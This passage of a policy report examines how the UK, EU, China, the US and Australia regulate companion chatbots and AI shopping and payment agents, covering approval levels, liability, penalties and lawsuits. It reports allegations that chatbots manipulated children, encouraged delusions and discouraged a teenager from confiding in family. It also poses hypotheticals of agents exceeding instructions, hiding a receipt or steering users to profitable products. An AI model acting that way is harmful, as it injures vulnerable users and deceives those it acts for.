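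California combines break reminders with the notice that the chatbot is not human, which obscures their different purposes. A user can know that her companion is software and still lose track of time. "You have been chatting for two hours" gives her useful information and implies no judgement of the relationship. It is less likely to hurt her than a statement that nobody is there, though this too is untested. The reminder helps only if she can then leave. Article 19 of China's measures requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to quit, and forbids it to keep her there by continuing the conversation.

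Frequent AI notices are harder to justify. They interrupt everyone, people may learn to dismiss them without reading, and they may distress some of the users they are supposed to protect. Providers could test for these effects, because the American laws set a minimum frequency but leave much of the wording and timing open. A company could randomly assign consenting adults to different versions, such as a bare AI notice or one that also suggests calling a friend, and follow them for several months. It should measure distress as well as hours of use, since a lonely person who leaves the app because of a reminder is not necessarily better off.

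A notice about the product's purpose might achieve more. An app could disclose that it earns money from subscriptions and that its character has instructions to win back users who lose interest. The policy experiment suggests that people respond to this kind of information, but nobody has shown that it weakens an existing attachment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that such a notice depends on what the company chooses to reveal, so they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If an audit found an instruction to make users feel guilty for leaving, the regulator should require the provider to delete it rather than disclose it.

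## Chatbots and agents that act on a user's behalf

A companion chatbot that can shop, book or send messages can harm its user even if nothing it writes is hurtful. It might cancel a man's insurance by mistake, or forward his complaints about his sister to her. A notice that the chatbot is an AI does not repair that damage. Most rules on companion chatbots regulate conversation, so they are poorly suited to such actions.

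Consumers can already get these products. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, reports that Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several other companies have built agents into their browsers and apps since early 2025.

Agents also change what consent covers. A user who tells an agent to keep the kitchen stocked approves an unknown number of purchases, and perhaps also a coffee subscription and an account with a new shop, whereas clicking "buy" approves one purchase at a known price. The chance of an error also grows with the number of actions. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and the errors are independent, a task with 20 actions has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). If the user had to approve each action and caught four errors in five, the chance of at least one getting through would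 fall to about 4%.

An agent may also contact the user first. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the UK's data protection authority, the ICO, can imagine agents that anticipate what people need and buy it without being asked. A companion's stored memories could make an agent's offers unusually persuasive, for example if they show that a user feels lonely on Sunday evenings. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that agents may steer people towards products that are more profitable for a company but suit them less well.

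### Who approves each action

The most useful way to describe an agent's autonomy is to ask who approves what it does.

| Arrangement | Who approves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | The user, who also carries out the action | The agent lists three pairs of shoes and the user buys one |
| Approval each time | The user, before every action | The agent fills the basket and waits |
| Standing permission | The user, once, by setting limits | The agent may buy any pair under £60 |
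| Open-ended goal | Nobody, for individual actions | The agent "looks after" the user's wardrobe and reports afterwards |
| Outside approval | Another person, such as a parent | The agent asks the father before it buys |

The UK's regulators published a similar scale in March 2026. According to the law firm Ashurst, its levels are "tool", "assistant", "operator", "collaborator" and "autonomous actor", and the regulators regarded the last two as largely theoretical. The CMA also found that month that consumer agents mostly searched, compared and started simple actions that the user confirmed.

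One product can use several of these arrangements at once. The CMA's example is an agent that manages a person's shopping and household finances. It looks for better deals by itself and carries out approved actions, such as cancelling a subscription, but it alerts the user before any decision that is irreversible or has a large effect. This is better than asking the user about every decision, because people who see thirty requests a day will start approving them without reading them.

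Stanford HAI stresses that an agent's degree of autonomy is a design choice, and that it matters whether the developer, the business deploying it or the user makes that choice. A setting that lets users require approval protects few people if the provider leaves it off by default.

### What an agent is in law

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before software developers did. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. An agent acting within the authority the principal has given can bind the principal to a contract. The agent also owes the principal loyalty, so an estate agent who sells a client's house may not secretly take money from the buyer.

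An AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. Courts would normally treat it as the user's tool. If it orders a coat, the contract is between the user and the shop. The user generally has to pay for a coat that matches the instructions, even if he dislikes it. The software has no legal duty of loyalty to him, and its provider has only the duties imposed by its contract with him or by statute.

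The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them. It also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, for example when a shop's ordering system gave them no chance to correct an error. It gives no similar right to someone whose own agent made the mistake.

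### The official texts on agents

| Place | Text on agents | Legal force | General law that applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | Policy document | Civil Code, consumer, data protection and algorithm rules |
| EU | Commission's explanation of the AI Act | Preliminary view of existing law | AI Act, consumer and data protection law, national contract law |
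| UK | CMA guidance and joint statements by regulators | Guidance on existing law | Consumer, contract, data protection and financial services law |
| US | NIST's standards work | Voluntary | Federal consumer and payments law, state contract law |
| Australia | No consumer rules specific to agents | None | Consumer and privacy law, and the duty of care once it starts |

Three Chinese government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Documents of this type set priorities for officials and industry, and they rank below binding rules such as China's measures on AI companions. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions*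 (2026), an official listed unauthorised actions among the risks of agents but also cited a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the text, which defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users must keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over it, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. Item 6 does not assign purchases to any of these groups, so it does not settle whether an agent may spend, for example, ¥50 without asking the user.

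The Opinions say less about responsibility. They ask companies to define each side's rights and responsibilities in fair user agreements, and to guard against addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly. They also call for filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors, but mostly self-assessment for everyday entertainment and office work. A companion chatbot that shops for its user could fall into either category, because it offers entertainment but handles money. The law firm Reed Smith notes that existing law, including rules on algorithms, data protection and liability, already binds companies using agents in China.

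The EU's AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models wide enough to cover them. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities may therefore require providers to build safeguards into an agent's design. The Commission calls these views preliminary. However, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has warned that the Act's definition may miss agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

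The duty to disclose that an AI is present also protects people an agent contacts. AAIF, an industry foundation that develops standards for agents, explains that the Commission's guidance lists agents as an example, so a restaurant employee who takes a booking call from one should learn at the start that it is an AI. The duty does not apply if the agent interacts only with the restaurant's booking software. Consumer law and each country's contract law, rather than the AI Act, determine who pays for an unwanted booking.

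### The UK's advice to companies

The UK has the most detailed official advice on AI agents for consumers and businesses. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

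That guidance is mainly for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. In its statement on Muse, the CMA (2026) applied the same law to agents that people use for themselves. Suppliers must explain the possible consequences of giving an agent more access or autonomy, and must do so when the user needs the information, not only at sign-up. Users must be able to control the agent easily. The terms must match the advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta changed its terms after discussions with the CMA, though the CMA did not say which terms changed.

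Data protection law also limits the personal data an agent may use. The ICO published a report on agents in January 2026, though it is not formal guidance, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the personal data their agents process, but finds it hard to tell which company in a supply chain has which duties. It also warns against defining the purposes for using data too broadly and against agents using more information than a task needs. For example, an agent needs only a calendar and a telephone number to book a haircut, but a provider that asks for permission to "help with your life" might claim to need all of a user's data.

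Agents that handle money may also need a licence. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some agents need authorisation at launch, and others may need it as they gain features. A company cannot avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider, according to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability.

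### The United States and Australia

US federal work on agents consists mainly of technical standards. NIST started an initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a separate NIST concept paper on how agents identify themselves and prove their authorisation. Such standards could let a shop check that an agent acts for a particular customer and may spend up to $50, but they would not create a right to a refund.

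Refunds depend on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments. But if a consumer gives another person access to an account, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. It is unclear how this rule applies to software. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) records that Representative Bill Foster raised a similar concern in June 2026, asking about legal certainty "when a payment goes off the rails". State laws on companion chatbots add little because their main duties concern conversation. Since January 2026, however, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

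Australia's new duty of care will probably apply to some agents. Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms* explains that the September 2026 draft covered "AI content and generation services" and required providers to protect Australians from seriously harmful material and conduct. A companion that also shops would fit that description more easily than a program that only pays bills. But the duty concerns online safety, so if a companion bought the wrong washing machine, Australian consumer law would still govern the purchase, including its rules on misleading conduct and unfair contract terms.

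### A 14-year-old, diet pills and a hidden receipt

Suppose a 14-year-old's companion chatbot can shop with her father's saved card. She asks it to order diet pills and hide the receipt.

When a father saves his card with a companion chatbot that his daughter uses, the provider's duties begin. In the UK, the provider must tell him clearly what the chatbot can buy without asking him. If it has identified his daughter as a minor through an age check, it should also tell him that she can start purchases. None of the official texts on agents expressly requires his approval for each purchase, so he would have to rely on the general duty to treat consumers fairly.

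When she asks for the pills, the rules on self-harm material and crisis protocols may apply, since some of them cover eating disorders. A chatbot that praised her plan to stop eating could break Australia's codes. One that replied "Done" and placed the order might produce no restricted material, although the order does more to get her the pills. Australia's duty of care could fit the order better, since the draft covered conduct harmful to children as well as material. The companion should refuse the order, ask how she is and offer her help.

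The shop also has duties, such as obeying New York's ban, in force since April 2024, on selling over-the-counter diet pills to anyone under 18. But the shop sees an adult's card and may not know that a child started the order. The companion's provider may be the only company that knows both the child's age and what she is buying. An identity standard could let the agent tell the shop that its user is under 18 without giving her name.

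Finally, the girl wants the receipt hidden from her father. UK law requires an online shop to confirm an order in a lasting form, such as an email, but an agent with access to the father's inbox could delete it. New York's 2026 law bars chatbots from encouraging minors to keep conversations secret, but here the secrecy was the girl's idea. China's Opinions protect the user's right to know and to have the final say, but the girl is the user, so a rule that only requires agents to obey their users would work against her father.

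The duty not to hide a payment should be owed to the person whose money the agent spends. The father needs to know the shop, the item and the price, but not the conversation in which she explained why she wanted the pills. If she bought a book with her own prepaid card, she would be the payer and could keep the receipt private.

### What minors can authorise and parents can control

A purchase that an agent makes for a minor is no more binding than one she makes herself. In England, minors are bound mainly by contracts for necessaries such as food and clothing, so a contract for diet pills would not bind her. American states generally let minors cancel most contracts. China's Civil Code requires a guardian's consent for many purchases by children aged 8 to 17, but not for those suited to their age, so a 14-year-old can buy a notebook without it. Each EU country has its own rules.

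Permission to use data is separate from permission to make purchases. In the UK, a child can consent to an online service's use of their personal data from the age of 13. The girl could therefore validly agree to let the companion remember her clothes size, but she would not be bound to pay for the pills. A provider should not treat one ticked box as both kinds of permission.

These rules protect the girl from the shop, but her father's refund may depend on what he authorised when he saved the card. The Federal Trade Commission dealt with a similar problem in 2014, when Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million for purchases children had made in apps. Apple had not told parents that entering a password for one purchase also opened a 15-minute window in which a child could make more. A card saved in a companion app can allow further purchases with no time limit.

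Parental controls often do not cover purchases that an agent makes for a child. Controls on chatbots typically cover content, hours of use, memory and alerts. App stores can ask parents to approve downloads and purchases inside apps, but this does not normally extend to physical goods that an agent orders from a website. The most useful control is at the point of payment, where a parent can approve each purchase, set a monthly limit and see a record that the child cannot delete, although this fails if the child has her own card.

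Who should answer for an unwanted purchase depends on what went wrong.

| Problem | Who should answer first |
| --- | --- |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | The agent's provider |
| The provider hid a risk or a commission | The agent's provider |
| The shop described the goods falsely or sold them to a child illegally | The shop |
| An adult regrets a clear instruction | The user, apart from any right to cancel |
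| A child used a parent's card | The provider, unless the parent knowingly allowed such purchases |

The table's allocation is sensible, but courts have not yet confirmed it for AI agents. The CMA's paper supports the first row by listing liability for acts outside the customer's instructions among its suggested safeguards. In the UK, buyers can also cancel many online purchases within 14 days of delivery, whoever was at fault. That right would not cover the pills if the girl had broken a health or hygiene seal.

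### Repeated payments for a man with dementia

Suppose a 79-year-old widower in England allows an agent to pay bills of up to £200 without asking him to confirm. Two years later he has dementia. Every few days he remembers a roofer's bill for £180, forgets that he has already paid it, and tells the agent to pay. By the end of the month the agent has paid the roofer £1,620 in nine payments for one repair.

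| Step | Existing duty | Sensible safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He sets up the agent | The provider explains the risks and gets FCA authorisation if the service needs it | A monthly limit as well as a limit per payment |
| His memory declines | No agent-specific duty to review his permission | Permission that expires unless he renews it |
| He asks to pay again | Businesses monitor their agents, and authorised firms avoid foreseeable harm to customers | A pause when a payment matches a bill already paid |
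| He confirms every payment | Data protection law limits what the provider may infer and share | A second approver whom he chose in advance |
| His daughter finds the payments | The roofer returns money paid by mistake | A complete log of instructions and payments |

The main gap appears as the user's memory declines. English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions and tests this for each decision, so a dementia diagnosis does not by itself cancel the permission the user gave the software. If the user had given a human agent ordinary authority over their money, that authority would normally end once the user could no longer manage such decisions. A lasting power of attorney would continue, but it puts a person the user trusts in charge. The software's permission continues until somebody switches it off.

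Asking him to approve each payment would not help much, because he would approve the ninth as sincerely as the first, so the UK advice on user control does not fully protect him. He needs someone else to approve unusual payments, ideally a relative or friend he chose while he was well. His agent could tell that person about a duplicate payment it had stopped, without mentioning dementia.

The provider does not have to diagnose him either. The ICO warns that agents may infer sensitive information, such as a person's health, without anyone intending it. Comparing a payment with earlier bills does not require inferring anything about his health, and it would also catch an accidental double payment by a healthy user.

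He may have trouble getting a refund from his bank, which will probably treat the payments as authorised because he asked for them. British banks must reimburse many victims of payment fraud, but that requirement does not cover a mistaken payment to an honest roofer. If the roofer has gone out of business, the family's best claim may be that the provider failed to treat a vulnerable customer fairly. The main evidence would be the log, which would show whether the software had all nine payments on record when it sent the last.

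### Are new rules necessary?

One argument for relying on existing law is that it already applies. Regulators have used it to make Meta change its terms and to obtain refunds for children's in-app purchases. A general duty of fairness also avoids having to define an agent. The Commission concedes that the boundary between agents and other AI is blurred and still shifting, and a statute with a poor definition could exclude new products. The CMA argues that sweeping regulation could hold back useful services, including agents that find cheaper energy for people who lack the time or confidence to switch suppliers.

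Supporters of new rules reply that consumer law mostly forbids deception and unfairness but does not require an agent to put its user first. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard notes that human agents such as lawyers have duties to serve their clients, and argues that policymakers must decide whether AI agents will primarily represent users or may serve the companies that deploy them. For example, an agent might recommend a £30 phone contract that pays the agent's provider a commission, although a £20 contract would suit the user equally well. Clearly disclosing the commission might satisfy consumer law, but a duty of loyalty would require the agent to recommend the cheaper contract.

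Agents also make it less effective to inform people before they buy, a method consumer law relies on. A shop can display the price, the renewal date and the right to cancel, but if only the agent reads them, the customer may first learn of the subscription from a bank statement. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises the UK regulators' view that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control. According to the article, companies want rules based on outcomes and tied to different levels of autonomy.

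The Meta example is also weaker than it looks, because Meta had told the CMA about its plans weeks before the launch. On 16 November 2026, the CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom wrote to ministers about personal agents through their joint forum, the DRCF (2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their criticism that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A regulator that hears of a product only after its release has to rely on complaints, and neither the girl nor the widower is likely to complain.

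On balance, existing law gives regulators enough power over misleading claims, unfair terms and excessive use of data, and a separate code for all agents would mostly repeat it. The two cases justify narrower requirements: the payer's approval when a minor starts a purchase, payment records that an agent cannot hide, and a total spending limit and end date for standing permissions. Regulators could write much of this into guidance on fair design now. A duty of loyalty would go further by prohibiting some commissions that are now legal if disclosed, so legislators should decide whether to impose it.

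## Who is liable and how the rules are enforced

Lawmakers can hold the provider of a companion chatbot responsible in four main ways. They can list specific duties, impose a general duty of care, require an assessment before launch, or let people sue after they have been harmed. Most places combine several of these.

Suppose a companion app shows a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but it stops detecting such mentions after about 200 messages. Late in a long role-play, a 16-year-old girl writes that she wants to die. The character answers as if this were part of the story, and the girl injures herself that night.

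| Route | What has to be shown | Who acts | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific duty | The company lacked something the law lists, such as a crisis protocol | Usually a regulator | After a breach, even if nobody is hurt |
| General duty of care | The company did not take reasonable steps against a foreseeable harm | A regulator and, in Australia, the user | After a breach, even if nobody is hurt |
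| Assessment before launch | The company did not examine the danger or file its report | A regulator or an app store | Before the girl can use the app |
| Lawsuit | A fault or defect contributed to her injury | The girl or her family | After she is hurt |

A specific duty is the easiest to check, but this app might pass because it has a protocol. A general duty fits the case better. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so another provider could hardly claim that the same failure was unforeseeable. An assessment could have prevented the injury if the testers had tried conversations of more than 200 messages, but only a lawsuit would compensate her.

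### Australia's duty and the right to sue

Australia's new law requires providers to take appropriate action, as far as reasonably practicable, to give Australians a safe online environment (Faisal, 2026, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law*). According to *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), the law firm Mallesons' analysis of the September draft, providers must protect everyone from the most serious material and conduct, such as encouragement of suicide, and must protect children from a wider range of material and from certain design features.

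Each provider has to assess the risks of its service every year, according to Information Age. Under the draft, eSafety could demand to see an assessment within 30 days, order the provider to fix a fault and summon people to give evidence. It could also authorise researchers to open accounts under false identities, for example to pose as teenagers on a companion app, as campaigners did on Character.AI in 2025 without a regulator's approval.

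Faisal reports that a measure's cost does not count in judging whether it is appropriate. Australian workplace safety law is more lenient and lets an employer reject a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A small chatbot company may still try to argue that a measure costs too much to be "reasonably practicable", and a court would then have to decide how that phrase fits with "appropriate".

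The right to sue, which the Greens secured in return for their votes, provides a second means of enforcement. Called It, relying on CryptoSlate's reading of the bill, reports that a claimant must show that the provider breached its duty and that the breach substantially contributed to the harm. One harmful conversation is not enough to prove a breach, so the girl would need evidence about the system, such as test results showing that the company knew its detector failed in long chats. Courts can award damages, including for emotional distress, and can order a company to change its conduct or apologise.

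Claimants have until their 21st birthday or six years after the harm, whichever is later, to sue. A child harmed at 9 would have 12 years, while one harmed at 16 would have six. The longer period for young children is sensible because they depend on their parents to bring a claim, and the parents may not know about the chatbot.

Tina Popa, a law lecturer whom So quotes, argues that regulators' fines may not be enough to change how the largest companies behave and that lawsuits make them more directly accountable. But Fraser and colleagues, writing about the American laws, point out that lawsuits are also expensive, time-consuming and stressful for claimants. Australia's external complaints body should help people whose losses are too small to justify going to court.

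The duty may not last long. Opposition leader Angus Taylor has said he would repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election, according to Faisal. The duty cannot begin before late November 2027, so a new government could start repealing the law before any court has interpreted the duty.

### Assessments before launch

China relies on assessments more than any of the other jurisdictions. Latham & Watkins explains that a provider must assess its companion service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launching the service or adding companion features to an existing product. It must do so again after a major technical change, when a serious security risk appears, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

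The report covers training data, responses to users in extreme situations, protections for minors and elderly people, complaints, and how the company fixed serious problems. It also covers the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. A company can only guess at these user figures before launch, so the second report, which can include data on actual use, is more useful for detecting overuse.

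If an app launches in January, reaches 100,000 monthly users by June and 1 million registrations the following spring, its provider must file a report at each point. Because the thresholds measure how many people a failure could affect and not how badly it could affect each of them, the provider of an app that levels off at 60,000 monthly users may have to file only the first report, even if many of those users talk to the app for hours every night.

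Provincial regulators review the reports on paper once a year. If a company has not done an assessment, regulators can order one and inspect its premises. Latham & Watkins does not mention a requirement that an official approve a report before launch, so the system depends heavily on companies' own accounts, as Australia's codes do. Separate Chinese rules, issued in March 2026, add an outside check by requiring expert review of some high-risk AI work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

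The EU's proposed KIDS Act would also leave providers to assess the risk of emotional dependence themselves. The Digital Services Act requires more of the largest platforms, which must assess their risks every year and pay for independent audits. An auditor who can read the test results is better able to spot a risk rating that is too low than a regulator who sees only the summary.

Assessments can also become evidence in court. If the company in the example had written that its detector failed after 200 messages and then launched anyway, the girl's lawyers would seek that document. This risk may lead companies to test more carefully or to write less down. Regulators can discourage companies from writing less down by prescribing the tests, including conversation length, and requiring the raw results.

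### Suing under California law

California's SB 243 relies mainly on users to enforce it. Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a provider's violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and damages equal to the greater of their proven loss or $1,000 per violation. Few lawyers would take a case worth $1,000 if the law didn't provide for legal fees.

The law does not define what counts as one violation. If a provider fails to send a known minor a break reminder on 20 evenings, that could be 20 violations or one continuing violation. The claimant must also show that the violation caused her injury, which is hard when the violation is a missing pop-up. The $1,000 minimum is therefore likely to matter most in group claims about a failure that affected many people in the same way. In a case about a death or serious injury, the proven loss would usually be far larger than the minimum.

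Before SB 243, families sued under general laws on negligence, product liability and deceptive business practices. The statute makes part of the claim easier to prove because a missing crisis protocol is now a breach in itself, so families don't have to persuade a court that a careful company would have had one.

New York's 2025 law gives the state attorney general the power to sue and seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. Fraser and colleagues describe the law as also allowing victims to sue, but its enforcement provision doesn't give them that power. A New York family would still have to bring its own case under general law.

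### Penalties for a provider with $2 billion in revenue

The table shows the approximate maximum penalties, in US dollars, for a provider with worldwide revenue of $2 billion a year, assuming each law applies to it.

| Law | Maximum | For this provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia's duty of care (not yet in force) | 5% of revenue or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater | $100 million |
| UK's Online Safety Act | 10% of revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | $200 million |
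| EU's AI Act, for banned manipulation | 7% of revenue or €35 million, whichever is greater | $140 million |
| EU's AI Act, for a missing AI notice | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater | $60 million |
| China's companion measures | 200,000 yuan, plus suspension | $30,000, plus lost business |
| California's SB 243 | Proven loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No fixed limit |
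| New York's 2025 law | $15,000 a day | $5.5 million for a full year |

The Chinese fine is about what this company earns in eight minutes. The California figure depends on the number of successful claims. At the minimum rate, 100,000 violations would match the Australian maximum, but a single family that proved a loss of $5 million could recover all of it.

These are maximum penalties, and actual penalties are usually lower. According to Stan, Communications Minister Anika Wells said that Australia's 5% falls between Canada's 3% and the EU's 6% for large platforms, and that European courts tend to impose only part of the maximum.

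Australia's maximum penalty is the higher of A$109.2 million (about US$79 million) and 5% of revenue. The percentage exceeds the fixed amount only for companies with revenue above about US$1.6 billion, so all smaller companies, including one as small as Nomi, face the same nominal maximum. The EU's AI Act instead applies the lower of its two figures to small companies. An Australian judge can choose a penalty that a small company could pay, but the company's lawyers will still have to plan for a penalty beyond its means.

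A Chinese provider can also be fined far more than the measures' 200,000-yuan limit under other laws. Latham & Watkins explains that the measures' own penalties apply where other laws set none. A provider that misused intimate chat histories, for example, could be fined under China's Personal Information Protection Law, which allows up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue for serious violations.

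### Why suspension can matter more

If China accounted for 10% of this provider's revenue, a one-month suspension there would cost it almost $17 million, more than 500 times the maximum fine under the companion measures. The provider could also lose users permanently, because people who talk to a companion every night will look for another one.

A suspension order also takes effect faster than a fine. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data with immediate effect. It did not fine the company until April 2025. The order could stop the app from collecting data from children who were using it in 2023, while the fine came too late to help them.

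However, a suspension also punishes users. The sudden loss of custom characters in China in July 2026 distressed people who had talked to them for years. China's measures also allow regulators to stop a provider from registering new users while it fixes a problem, which still costs the company money but lets existing users keep their companions. An immediate shutdown makes more sense when the app endangers existing users, for example by encouraging self-harm.

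British law reaches a similar result by letting Ofcom ask a court to order payment services, advertisers or internet providers to stop doing business with a service that breaks the Online Safety Act. This could work against a foreign companion app that ignores fines, as long as the Act covers the app.

### App stores and model hosts

A regulator can find the two large mobile app stores much more easily than hundreds of small companion apps. China's measures require app stores to verify that a companion app has completed its safety assessment and filings before listing it. If an app breaks the rules, the store must act, for instance by warning the provider, suspending the service or removing the app. Removal may put a provider out of business even if it can afford a 200,000-yuan fine.

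Australia's codes use a different kind of gatekeeper, the sites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face. These sites must offer users a way to complain, report to eSafety, and enforce the terms that require their customers to comply with the code. Fraser and colleagues interpret "customers" to include both the companies that publish models and the developers who build apps with them.

The duty of care will continue this approach. The Australian Government's May issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), says the duty will apply throughout the "tech stack", including to hosting services. According to Mallesons, the September draft also covered app stores and companies that install certain internet equipment. The minister can exempt low-risk services, and Mallesons expects the scheme to rely heavily on that power.

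Gatekeepers such as app stores and model hosts can check paperwork and respond to complaints, but they rarely see what a chatbot writes. A model host can remove a model designed to produce abusive role-play, but it cannot monitor the conversations of people who have already downloaded the model or take their copies back. App stores have no control over companions that people use through a web browser. Apple and Google, which run the largest stores outside China, also offer their own AI assistants, so a law that makes them remove apps should give smaller competitors a way to appeal.

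### What regulators and plaintiffs have done so far

Enforcement against companion chatbots has produced few final decisions. The table separates findings from allegations and settlements.

| Case | Stage | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy's Garante against Luka | Decision and €5 million fine, April 2025 | Added age checks after the 2023 order |
| eSafety's notices to four companion companies | Compulsory questions, October 2025 | Answered, and changed or withdrew their services to different degrees |
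| US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Compulsory questions to seven companies, September 2025 | Character.AI said it would work with the commission |
| Families against Character.AI and Google | Agreed to settle, January 2026 | Character.AI claimed free speech protection, and Google denied designing or running the app |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Lawsuit filed January 2026 | Pointed to its safety features and its ban on open-ended chat for minors |
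| Adam Raine's parents against OpenAI | Lawsuit filed August 2025 | Denied causing his death |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | Lawsuits filed June and October 2026 | Described its protections as "industry-leading" |

The Italian decision to fine Luka is the clearest finding against a companion provider, but it concerned data protection and did not establish that Luka's chatbot, Replika, made anyone dependent or unwell. The Garante found that, when it intervened in 2023, Luka had no adequate legal basis for processing users' data and its privacy notice was deficient. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no way to check users' ages. It later introduced age checks, which the Garante still considered inadequate.

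eSafety's notices and the American inquiry were demands for information rather than accusations. eSafety could seek penalties of up to A$825,000 a day from a company that did not answer. It published what it learned within five months. The Federal Trade Commission sent its questions to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and nearly a year later it had taken no public action. The Australian notices have been more useful to parents so far, because they revealed which services lacked filters and helpline referrals.

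### The claims against Character.AI and OpenAI

Families from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had sexually exploited or manipulated their children and that the company had released a dangerous product without proper safeguards. Google was a defendant because it had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in 2024. The settlement filings did not disclose the terms and contained no admission of liability. The settlements do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, since a company may settle because the evidence against it is strong, but also to avoid publicity or the cost of a trial.

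Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had misused the product and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is correct, the referral system worked in the narrow sense that it told him to seek help. The court would still face the harder question of what a careful company should do when a user has ignored dozens of referrals and keeps writing about suicide.

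The states' claims are broader. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. A state that sues over deceptive claims may not have to prove what caused a particular death. It can compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew from its own tests.

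Social media cases show how large such claims can become. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing platforms that were dangerous to young people, and Meta later agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several states, according to Information Age. In both social media and chatbot cases, plaintiffs blame features that the company chose, which helps them avoid arguments about what any single user or chatbot wrote. Chatbot companies will still argue that the social media cases concerned feeds and notifications, not conversations.

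### Product or platform?

If a US court treats a chatbot as a product, a family can hold its maker liable for injuries caused by a defect without proving that the maker was negligent.

In May 2025, in the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A claim about a missing age check therefore counts as a product claim, while one about a character's opinion on death would not. A claim that a chatbot was trained to keep users talking is harder to classify, because that design is visible only in what the chatbot writes.

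Conway was deciding whether the lawsuit could proceed, so she assumed that the family's allegations were true. She also let claims continue against Google as a possible supplier of components. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but do not have to.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It protects a forum, for example, when a user posts a false accusation. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so Conway did not rule on it. OpenAI has raised it in the Raine family's lawsuit.

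The defence fits chatbots poorly because the provider's model composes the replies. Nobody else wrote the sentences that Adam Raine read, although OpenAI can argue that its model draws on other people's text and responds to what the user writes. The defence is stronger for a character that a user created on Character.AI, at least where the harmful words come directly from that user's instructions, but even then the company's model turned those instructions into a conversation.

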